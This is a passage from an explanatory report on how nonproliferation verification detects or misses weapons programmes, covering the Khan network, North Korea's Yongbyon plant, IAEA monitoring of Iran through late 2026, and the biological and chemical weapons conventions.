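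The IAEA then investigated how far Libya had got. It found no sign that anyone had worked on the weapon design, and judged the country unable to make bomb components. The thousands of advanced centrifuges were incomplete because none of their rotating parts had arrived. Inspectors had also found specks of highly enriched uranium on some equipment, which could have meant Libya was hiding enrichment work. In 2005 Pakistan sent the agency centrifuge parts for comparison, and the results supported Libya's explanation that the specks had come with the imported equipment.

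Much of the network's information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form and could not simply be shipped away. The IAEA warned that the electronic form made the information easier to use and pass on.

### Twenty-eight years

Khan's purchasing operation ran for about 28 years before the seizure, and he had been selling to other countries for at least 16 of those years, starting with the 1987 deal with Iran. Albright and Hinderstein describe "more than two decades" of buying and selling. Pakistan arrested him in February 2004 and gave him a conditional pardon after he confessed on television. The government did not let foreign investigators question him in person.

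For much of that time, deciding what to do about the network was harder than noticing it. Western agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, and American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. Waiting to act may have helped them learn who else was involved, but it also gave Iran time to learn from the machines it had bought and develop its own.

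### The hall with the blue roof

On 12 November 2010 North Korea took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, to a building at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. He expected to see a few small groups of centrifuges at most. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes how he looked down through a window on two long halls, where his hosts said 2,000 centrifuges were running. He thought the control room would have fitted into a modern American plant.

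Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a disused workshop for reactor fuel. The North Koreans said they had started the conversion in April 2009 and finished a few days before his later visit. Satellites had photographed Yongbyon for decades, and the images showed the building's new blue roof, about 120 metres long, but nobody outside the country had realised what was under it.

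Hecker measured the two halls at 1,200 to 1,500 square metres in total. At 160 watts per square metre, they would need only about 190 to 240 kilowatts. If the stated capacity was right, the plant could make up to 2 tonnes of reactor fuel a year or, after some rearrangement, up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium, which at 90% enrichment is nearly one and a half significant quantities. Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running. He was more worried that a similar plant might exist somewhere else, since this one had gone unnoticed in the middle of a closely watched site.

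Analysts had already found signs that North Korean specialists had trained at Khan's laboratory and that the country was buying equipment through Chinese companies. They could tell from the purchases that North Korea was interested in centrifuges, but not how many it had or where it had put them. Hecker wrote that the plant far exceeded his estimates and those of most other analysts. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, concluded that the machines he saw appeared to copy a Pakistani design.

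### Could a state do without foreign parts?

Tracking purchases finds a programme only if the programme has to buy things. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that programmes no longer have to, because nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. Engineering that was advanced in the 1950s had become ordinary by the 1980s, and a state that wants only a few bombs can accept a slow, inefficient machine.

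Kemp's evidence comes from the histories of 20 countries, 13 of which built centrifuges without outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a sympathetic review by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. Some officials had expected this. A declassified report by the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, written around 1960, judged that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult to build", according to the National Security Archive (2012). Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about equipment and more about why states want the bomb. He points out in MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries able to build one have chosen not to.

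Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. He accepts that they slow a programme down and make high-performance machines harder to build. He also treats Libya as an exception, held back by its own institutions. This view has some support, since much of what Khan sold Libya was barely unpacked.

The main reply is that the states that caused most alarm did buy abroad. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all used foreign designs or parts, and all left a trail of orders, shipments or middlemen who talked. Albright and Hinderstein doubt that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without Khan. Iran and North Korea also ran their own illicit purchasing, which suggests that making everything at home was not easy. Several of the countries that developed centrifuges alone, such as Italy and Sweden, were advanced industrial economies.

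This is a good reply to the claim that controls no longer matter, but it has two weaknesses. States may buy parts because it is quicker, so their purchases do not prove that they had no alternative. The record is also biased towards programmes that left evidence. If a state had built a small plant using only its own workshops, the plant might be missing from the record.

Making everything at home would probably still slow a state down. It would have to train engineers, break many machines and work out for itself what Khan's customers could read in a drawing. If that adds five years, and the monthly risk of exposure through a defector or an intercepted call is only 2%, the chance that someone discovers the programme in those extra years is about 70%. This delay is a reason to keep the controls even if Kemp is right that they cannot stop a determined state.

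## Iran, 2002 to 2026: continuous monitoring and its loss

Iran began dealing with Khan's network in 1987. By 2002 it was building a plant for tens of thousands of centrifuges and had not told the IAEA. Under a deal signed in 2015, inspectors could watch much of the programme around the clock. By late 2026 they could visit only one power station.

### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site near Natanz. Some accounts say a foreign intelligence service had given the group its information. The group thought the site was a plant for making reactor fuel, but satellite photographs published that December showed large underground halls, which suggested centrifuges instead. When Mohamed ElBaradei visited in February 2003, he saw about 160 finished centrifuges and halls with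 room for some 50,000.

Iran argued that it had not yet been required to report the plant. Under the rule it then followed, a state normally had to send the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires the design as soon as the state decides to build. It announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old rule, although the IAEA holds that a state cannot make this change alone.

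Iran used the old rule again to defend its second plant, Fordow, which lies under a mountain near Qom and has room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, probably after learning that the United States, Britain and France knew of it. Four days later the leaders of those countries announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site for years.

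Inspectors did not find either plant, but their wipe samples revealed that Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium. In 2003 Iran said it had developed the centrifuges without such tests. It then delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and in October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. Iran said the highly enriched particles came from imported equipment, and parts that Pakistan sent to the IAEA in 2005 supported this explanation for most of the particles.

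Samples were also useful at a plant that inspectors already visited regularly. In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without notifying the inspectors. Samples taken there contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60%. Iran said the enrichment level had fluctuated briefly. Inspectors could not tell from the particles how much of this uranium Iran had made, but they found no stock of it.

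From 2019, inspectors also found particles of processed uranium at sites Iran had never declared. The IAEA records that its Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 for failing to cooperate over such sites.

### Why most of the work comes first

Enriching uranium to 5% takes most of the work needed to make bomb material. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5%, which leaves 140. It then removes about 128 more to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%.

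Engineers calculate the effort in separative work units (SWU). A plant turns a quantity F of feed into a quantity P of product and a quantity W of waste, and the work is:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

Here p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed, and quantities are in kilograms. The value function is V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. If the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, it needs 6,062 kg of feed and produces about 6,035 kg of waste. The separative work required is 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869, or about 5,360 separative work units (SWU).

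If the plant starts with uranium enriched to 5% and its waste has the same U-235 concentration as natural uranium, it needs only 578 kg of feed. The enrichment work is 27.8 × 1.758 + 550.5 × 4.869 − 578.3 × 2.650, or about 1,200 SWU. The other 78% of the total work went into reaching 5%.

The table repeats the calculation for higher starting levels, assuming that the plant can reuse its waste as feed for an earlier stage. The last column gives the IAEA's estimate of Iran's stock of uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride on 13 June 2025.

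| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed for one bomb | Work left (SWU) | Share of the total work | Iran's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 6,062 kg | 5,360 | 100% | not included |
| 5% | 578 kg | 1,200 | 22% | 6,024 kg |
| 20% | 157 kg | 260 | 5% | 184 kg |
| 60% | 49 kg | 62 | 1% | 441 kg |

A stock at 60% therefore shortens the breakout time, which is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. A small plant with 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing 5 SWU a year, would need more than six years to produce that material from natural uranium, but less than four weeks from uranium at 60%. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a working weapon, which could take much longer, but inspectors might see little of that work.

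The Algemeiner's *IAEA Report Says Iran Must Allow Inspections, Points at Isfahan* (2026) reports that, by an IAEA yardstick, the 60% stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. That figure comes from dividing the stock's uranium-235 content, about 265 kg, by 25 kg per weapon. The table implies nine because some of the uranium-235 would end up in the waste during enrichment.

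### What the 2015 deal let inspectors see

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which it was allowed to use 5,060 to enrich uranium, all at Natanz. It was allowed to enrich only to 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level. It also removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium.

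The monitoring covered each stage of production. At Natanz, inspectors fitted the pipes with a device that measured enrichment continuously. A detector counted gamma rays from uranium-235, while pressure and temperature sensors measured the total amount of gas in the pipe. If the gamma count doubled at the same pressure and temperature, the enrichment level had doubled. Previously, inspectors had to take a sample and wait for a laboratory result.

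Spare centrifuges went into storage under electronic seals. Each seal passes light through a loop of optical fibre, and opening the loop interrupts the light. The seal records the time of the interruption and can transmit its status to inspectors, who no longer have to collect and examine a metal seal.

Inspectors also used cameras and visits to monitor the workshops that made the centrifuges' rotor tubes and bellows (the flexible joints between tubes), and they could follow uranium from the ore mills onwards. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to divert uranium and parts from this system or set up a second supply of both. If a secret programme needed four hidden operations, each with an independent 30% chance of discovery in a year, the probability of discovering at least one in that year would be 76%.

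The deal also created a channel for approved purchases. A supplier who wanted to sell Iran controlled nuclear or dual-use goods had to apply through the UN Security Council, and a commission of the deal's parties reviewed the application. Any purchase of such goods outside the channel was a violation, so investigators did not have to prove what a steel tube was for, which had been the difficulty with Khan's orders.

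The deadline for resolving access to a suspected undeclared site was 24 days. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access. If they could not agree, the commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it. A decision needed the votes of five of the commission's eight members, so the United States, the three European states and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

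Monitoring Iran was cheap compared with the sums at stake. The IAEA (2025) put the yearly cost of this monitoring and of applying the Additional Protocol there at €10.4 million, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions.

### How the limits added up to a year

The negotiators wanted a breakout time of about a year. American officials estimated that it had been two to three months before the deal. A year would give inspectors time to detect a breach and governments time to agree on a response.

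The limits imply roughly that figure. Iran's basic centrifuge did about 0.9 SWU a year, much less than some estimates for the Pakistani original, so the permitted 5,060 did about 4,550 SWU a year. The permitted stock contained 203 kg of uranium, and enriching it to 3.67% had already taken about 940 SWU. Subtracting that from 5,360 SWU leaves 4,420 SWU of work, which the centrifuges could do in just under 12 months. Reinstalling the stored machines would have shortened this, but inspectors would have noticed the broken seals.

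Critics objected that the limits would expire:

| Measure | Duration |
|---|---|
| Limit of 5,060 working centrifuges, purchasing channel | 10 years |
| Limits on stock and enrichment level, no enrichment at Fordow | 15 years |
| Surveillance of rotor production | 20 years |
| Surveillance of uranium from the ore mills | 25 years |

Supporters pointed out that much of the monitoring would outlast the limits, but detection has to come early enough to allow a response before the material is finished. If Iran had installed many thousands of advanced centrifuges after 15 years, it could have produced material for a bomb within weeks, and even immediate detection would have left little time. President Obama himself said in 2015 that breakout time could fall almost to zero in the later years of the deal. His administration replied that the deal at least delayed this, and that a later US government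 would have the same options and better information.

Critics also objected that Iranian officials repeatedly said military sites were closed to inspectors, and that 24 days was long enough to clean a site. The second objection was doubtful where Iran had handled uranium, since inspectors had still found particles in the renovated workshop in Tehran after months of delay. It was stronger for work that leaves no uranium behind, such as making rotors or testing conventional explosives for a bomb design, because Iran could move the equipment out in a few days.

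### Losing sight of the machines

The IAEA reported until 2019 that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States nevertheless left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. President Trump's objections included the deal's expiry dates and its lack of limits on missiles. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60%. The US withdrawal led to a short breakout time earlier than the 2030s, when it had been expected under the deal.

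On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the modified Code 3.1 and the deal's extra monitoring. The cameras continued to run under a temporary arrangement, but Iran kept the recordings and promised to hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2022, after the Board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras and the devices that measured enrichment. The agency never received the recordings.

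Inspectors still visited the declared plants and measured the uranium. The IAEA (2024) said it was regularly inspecting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow when its head, Rafael Grossi, toured them in November 2024. The agency therefore knew fairly well how much enriched uranium Iran had at its declared sites, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made.

### Two wars

On 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's non-compliance finding, Iran notified the IAEA of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

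The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA and Western governments believe most of the highly enriched uranium is still intact. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from the plants' past operating records.

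Inspections partly resumed that autumn. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for all declared sites. Britain, France and Germany had already begun to restore the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 deal, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution against Iran, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Even so, by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The other was an unfinished power station with no nuclear material.

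The IAEA's report of 27 February, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), mentions American-Iranian negotiations in Geneva the day before and technical talks due in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections. A ceasefire followed on 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

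Inspectors were back at the Bushehr power station from 1 to 3 June, although an attack had damaged a structure about 350 metres from its reactor. Later that month, Grossi said the memorandum gave inspectors access. But Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans for such access. Iran said fighting resumed in July. The 17 August deadline for a final agreement passed without one.

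### A plant without an address

The Isfahan enrichment plant is the clearest example of what the IAEA no longer knows. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or status, or whether it contained nuclear material, and that it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets in June 2025. Iran says the plant was "subjected to" attack, but the agency has been unable to check this.

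Iran also stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in the Isfahan tunnels. In February 2026 the agency reported seeing regular vehicle traffic at the entrance in commercial satellite images. It could not tell whether the vehicles were moving uranium, bringing in building materials or doing something else.

Satellites are of little use for tracking the uranium itself. As solid uranium hexafluoride, Iran's whole stock of 60% enriched uranium would weigh about 650 kg and take up roughly 130 litres. Iran has to divide it among small cylinders to prevent an accidental chain reaction, but a few lorries could carry them all.

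Such a stock would also make the Isfahan plant more dangerous than its size suggests. A hall with 170 advanced centrifuges could turn the 60% stock into material for about one bomb a month, though it would be too small to matter much to a state starting with natural uranium.

### Why a visit would not restore the record

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where material and equipment are, which inspectors maintain with seals, cameras and visits. As long as the record has no gaps, they can rely on their earlier measurements.

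Once there is a gap in the record, inspectors can measure the material they find but not any that is missing. Suppose they return to Isfahan and Iran shows them 395 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The missing 46 kg would contain more than one significant quantity. Iran might say, perhaps truthfully, that bombs had burst several cylinders. Samples from the rubble could confirm that some uranium had leaked, but probably could not show whether the loss was 4 kg or 46 kg.

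Centrifuges pose a different problem, because nobody established how many Iran made after February 2021. Suppose it made 200 a month until June 2025 and hid one in 20. It would then have hidden 10 a month for 52 months, or 520 centrifuges, enough for three small plants of the size above. Inspectors would not find these by counting all the machines in the halls that Iran showed them.

Inspectors could try to rebuild the record from production logs, deliveries of carbon fibre, broken rotors and interviews with staff, each of which would narrow the estimate of how many centrifuges Iran could have made. In South Africa in the early 1990s, inspectors used operating records to reconstruct how much highly enriched uranium the country had produced for its abandoned weapons programme. Some uncertainty remained even though the government was willing to open its files. In Iran, the strikes may have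 destroyed records as well as centrifuges, and inspectors would end up with a range rather than a single number. A range of a few hundred centrifuges would be alarming unless they could account for all the uranium enriched to 60%.

Delay makes the reconstruction harder. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by early December 2026 it had not been able to verify Iran's stock for almost 18 months.

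### Iran's reasons and the replies

Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, presented Iran's case to the agency's Board of Governors on 9 September 2026. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), he calls safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible" and points out that the agency withdrew its inspectors for safety. He cites articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covering impossibility of performance and fundamental changes of circumstance. He also argues that the war, not Iran, broke the continuity of knowledge, and that the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material.

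Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, replied on behalf of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. She accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but cited the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out. The IAEA also holds that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement, and told Iran in February that cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats.

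Iran has a fair point about the war, since inspectors could not work in a plant under bombardment and the attacks interrupted the checks on its uranium. But the danger does not explain why Iran has sent no report on the damaged plants or the uranium they held. The agency also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at the offices of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, but Iran did not accept. The war also did not cause the gap in the centrifuge record, which began more than four years earlier.

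The agency has not shown that Iran diverted uranium. But under the safeguards agreement, the Board can act if the agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion. Otherwise, a state could avoid any finding by keeping inspectors out.

Iran also fears that information from inspections will help its enemies attack it. After the first strikes, Iranian officials and members of parliament accused the agency of passing information to Israel, which the agency denied. In November 2026 Iran cited an American reward for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

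The charge is weak as an explanation of the strikes on Natanz and Fordow, since Western intelligence services had located Fordow before inspectors saw it and both sites had been public knowledge for years. The fear is more reasonable for the uranium's present location, because if Iran has moved the cylinders, its enemies may not know where they are. A declaration would be confidential, but the agency reports its findings to a Board on which the United States sits, and inspectors' visits to a new site could attract attention. Coe and Vaynman described the same trade-off between transparency and security in Iraq, but Iran's attackers have already bombed the sites it declared.

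The agency has said it can take Iran's security concerns into account when arranging visits. Its November report proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran could begin with a written account of the stock, then let inspectors measure a few cylinders at a place it chooses. That would reveal less than a full declaration but would not account for the remaining cylinders.

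### Detection without an agreed response

Iran's main breaches of the 2015 limits were publicly known. Every quarter, the IAEA reported the growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Better sensors would hardly have helped, because governments disagreed about what to do with the information.

After the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council's permanent members agreed to order Iran to stop enriching uranium and then to impose sanctions. The 2015 deal included a veto-proof procedure for restoring those sanctions, which gave Iran a reason to stay within the deal's limits as long as it was receiving sanctions relief. But the United States restored its own sanctions in 2018, while Iran was still keeping to the main limits, and the deal gave Iran no effective remedy. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, after Iran's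 nuclear sites had been bombed. Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions, and Iran refuses to recognise them.

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council discussed the matter on 27 October. The referral is widely seen as symbolic, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

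The other response was force. Defenders of the June 2025 strikes can argue that Iran's breakout time had fallen to days or weeks, too short for sanctions or more diplomacy to work, and that the strikes wrecked the plants that made it so short. But in March 2025, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need for a breakout at its known sites, but they also ended the inspections that would have given warning of one. Before the strikes, the IAEA could say where nearly all of Iran's 60% enriched uranium was. A breakout at a hidden plant is now harder to rule out, and nobody outside Iran can reliably estimate how long one would take.

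The attacks may also affect how much other governments tell inspectors. Israel and the United States bombed plants that were under safeguards, and a government that expects the same may prefer not to declare its next plant. Iran is a poor example of a state attacked for being open, however, because it had concealed activities and obstructed the agency for years.

At the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. On 5 December, Araghchi said in Doha that Iran would negotiate on the basis of the June memorandum if it was confident that Washington was serious. The same day, a commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said the Strait of Hormuz was still closed and promised to break the American blockade. Iranian officials have said they will accept inspections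 again only as part of a wider agreement.

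## The Biological Weapons Convention and other agreements without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, no organisation that could employ them, and none of the monitoring that Iran later accepted for its enrichment plants. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Only Russia has made such a complaint. In 2022 it accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

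### Why the convention has no inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, more than two years before the convention was ready. His advisers thought the weapons were slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, but cheap enough to tempt poorer countries. The convention therefore required the United States to give up nothing it still wanted. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and Britain, which proposed the treaty, doubted that anyone could verify it. The British draft provided only for investigations of alleged attacks, and the final text left out even those.

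Inspection faced real technical obstacles. Nuclear accounting works because uranium and plutonium do not multiply, whereas a bacterial culture that doubles every hour grows nearly 17 million-fold in a day if it has enough food and space. A state could destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a single vial, so inspectors have no equivalent of the significant quantity to look for.

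Equipment is no better evidence of a weapons programme, because vaccine makers and breweries also use fermenters. The convention allows states to keep dangerous germs for peaceful and protective purposes, such as testing vaccines, so the same flask can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives the microscopic size of some lethal agents as one reason why military biotechnology is so hard to tell from civilian. A germ laboratory also produces no unusual heat or seismic signal, and releases nothing like the krypton from a reprocessing plant.

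A large programme still has to buy supplies. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and that it could not account for 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. But the Security Council had given those inspectors sweeping powers after the Gulf War, and no state has accepted anything similar under the convention.

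### A programme of 60,000 people

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme just after signing the convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, more than twice as many as worked on Iraq's nuclear programme. By his account, a single plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in some seven months of wartime production. Some specialists think Alibek exaggerated parts of this, but other former staff and later visits confirmed that the programme was very large.

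Western governments did not learn the scale of Biopreparat for more than 15 years. They would probably have detected a nuclear programme with as many staff sooner, because analysts could have matched any rumour to a reactor or an enrichment hall. Biopreparat's buildings looked like pharmaceutical plants, and some did make medicines.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, a city in the Urals. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American officials suspected that the victims had inhaled spores from a military laboratory in the city.

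Both explanations were consistent with what outsiders knew. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region, and people catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the Soviet account plausible after Soviet doctors presented it in Washington in 1988.

Evidence in Sverdlovsk could show whether the outbreak came from bad meat or from the laboratory. Eating spores mainly damages the gut, whereas inhaling them damages the chest. Bad meat would also have caused cases wherever people had bought it, while a cloud of spores would have caused them along a line downwind. Tissue samples kept by two local pathologists showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 and 1993 Meselson's team interviewed families and mapped where each victim had been. Most had been in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres south from the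 laboratory during the day on 2 April. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, and the wind had blown in that direction that day. President Yeltsin had already said in May 1992 that the military was responsible.

Meselson's team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and just under a gram of spores. Inspectors might therefore have to look for very little material, and the outbreak alone could not prove a breach of the convention, because a laboratory testing vaccines might hold that much. Doctors with access to the bodies could have established the cause of death within weeks, but proving that the Soviet Union was making weapons required testimony from witnesses.

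### Defectors and visits

The first important witness was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments raised his account with Moscow privately, partly because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, including Pasechnik's former institute. They saw large fermenters and chambers for testing clouds of germs, but their hosts refused them samples and kept them out of some rooms.

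A Soviet team toured four American sites that December. Alibek, who was on the team, later wrote that he had believed the United States had its own secret programme until the visit convinced him it did not. The lack of inspections had therefore also allowed a false suspicion of a complying state to persist, which made it easier for Soviet officials to justify their own breach.

Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. Yeltsin banned the offensive programme that April, and in September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their biological sites to one another. They exchanged a few visits to civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, for which Russian experts chose plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The visits stopped because the three governments could not agree on rules for military laboratories. Western inspectors have never seen inside Russia's main military biological laboratories.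 The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, and Russia denies it.

### The draft protocol of 2001

In 1995 members of the convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have added inspections. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites, chosen at random, and members could have asked it to investigate suspected breaches.

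On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that visits could not expose cheating, because a laboratory doing permitted research has the same germs and equipment as one developing weapons. They also feared that visits would reveal companies' trade secrets and the country's plans for defending itself against biological attack.

Supporters replied that the protocol did not need to catch every cheat, because it would force a cheating state to lie consistently in its declarations and to visitors, and would give honest states a way to answer accusations. Hosts could have covered sensitive equipment, as chemical companies already could under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American projects, including a small germ plant that officials had built in Nevada from commercial equipment to see how easily terrorists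 could do the same. The government called the work defensive, but critics suspected that it wanted to avoid questions about such projects.

The strength of the American argument depends on the size of the programme. Suppose inspectors visit each site twice in ten years and have a 10% chance per visit of noticing something wrong at a guilty one. A state with a single weapons laboratory would have an 81% chance of escaping detection. A state with 20 such sites would face 40 visits, and its chance would be about 1.5%. A well-rehearsed cover story shared by all the sites would raise that figure, because inspectors who were fooled on one visit would tend to be fooled on the others. Even so, the protocol might well have caught a programme like the Soviet one, though probably not a small one. The American officials were right about small programmes, but without the protocol inspectors do not visit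 large ones either.

### Talks in Geneva in 2026

Governments resumed formal talks on verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and continued into 2026.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text by the end of August. That figure overstates their progress, because the remainder contains the hardest questions and no paragraph binds any state until all states accept the whole text. One open question is whether any future verification arrangement could be legally binding, which the United States has queried. Iran and Russia have objected to other parts of the draft. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned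 that the process "risks imploding" without agreement.

If adopted, the draft would create one body for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a further working group to discuss verification, but there would still be no inspectors. The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 with a message from UN secretary-general António Guterres. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports his complaint that the convention provides no way to verify compliance.

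### Chemical weapons: inspectors at the declared sites

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires declarations and inspections. States declare their weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle chemicals useful for weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the destruction of the weapons and inspects a sample of the factories every year.

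A ban on chemical weapons is easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to use it on a large scale, and has to make it from precursor chemicals that inspectors can trace through sales records. Replacing a destroyed stock means making more in a factory.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state. The host can't refuse, although it may cover sensitive equipment. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state has used this right in the almost 30 years it has existed. A government that asks for an inspection may expose its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state comes out stronger. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. The right may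 have deterred some cheats, but without a test nobody can say how many.

The record with declared weapons is very good. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and UN News' *Syria* (2025) notes that by 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stocks. The record is worse for undeclared weapons. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared, but the next year somebody used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

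### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that Syria joined under Russian and American pressure, to avoid Western airstrikes. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, and other countries destroyed the chemicals it handed over in 2014.

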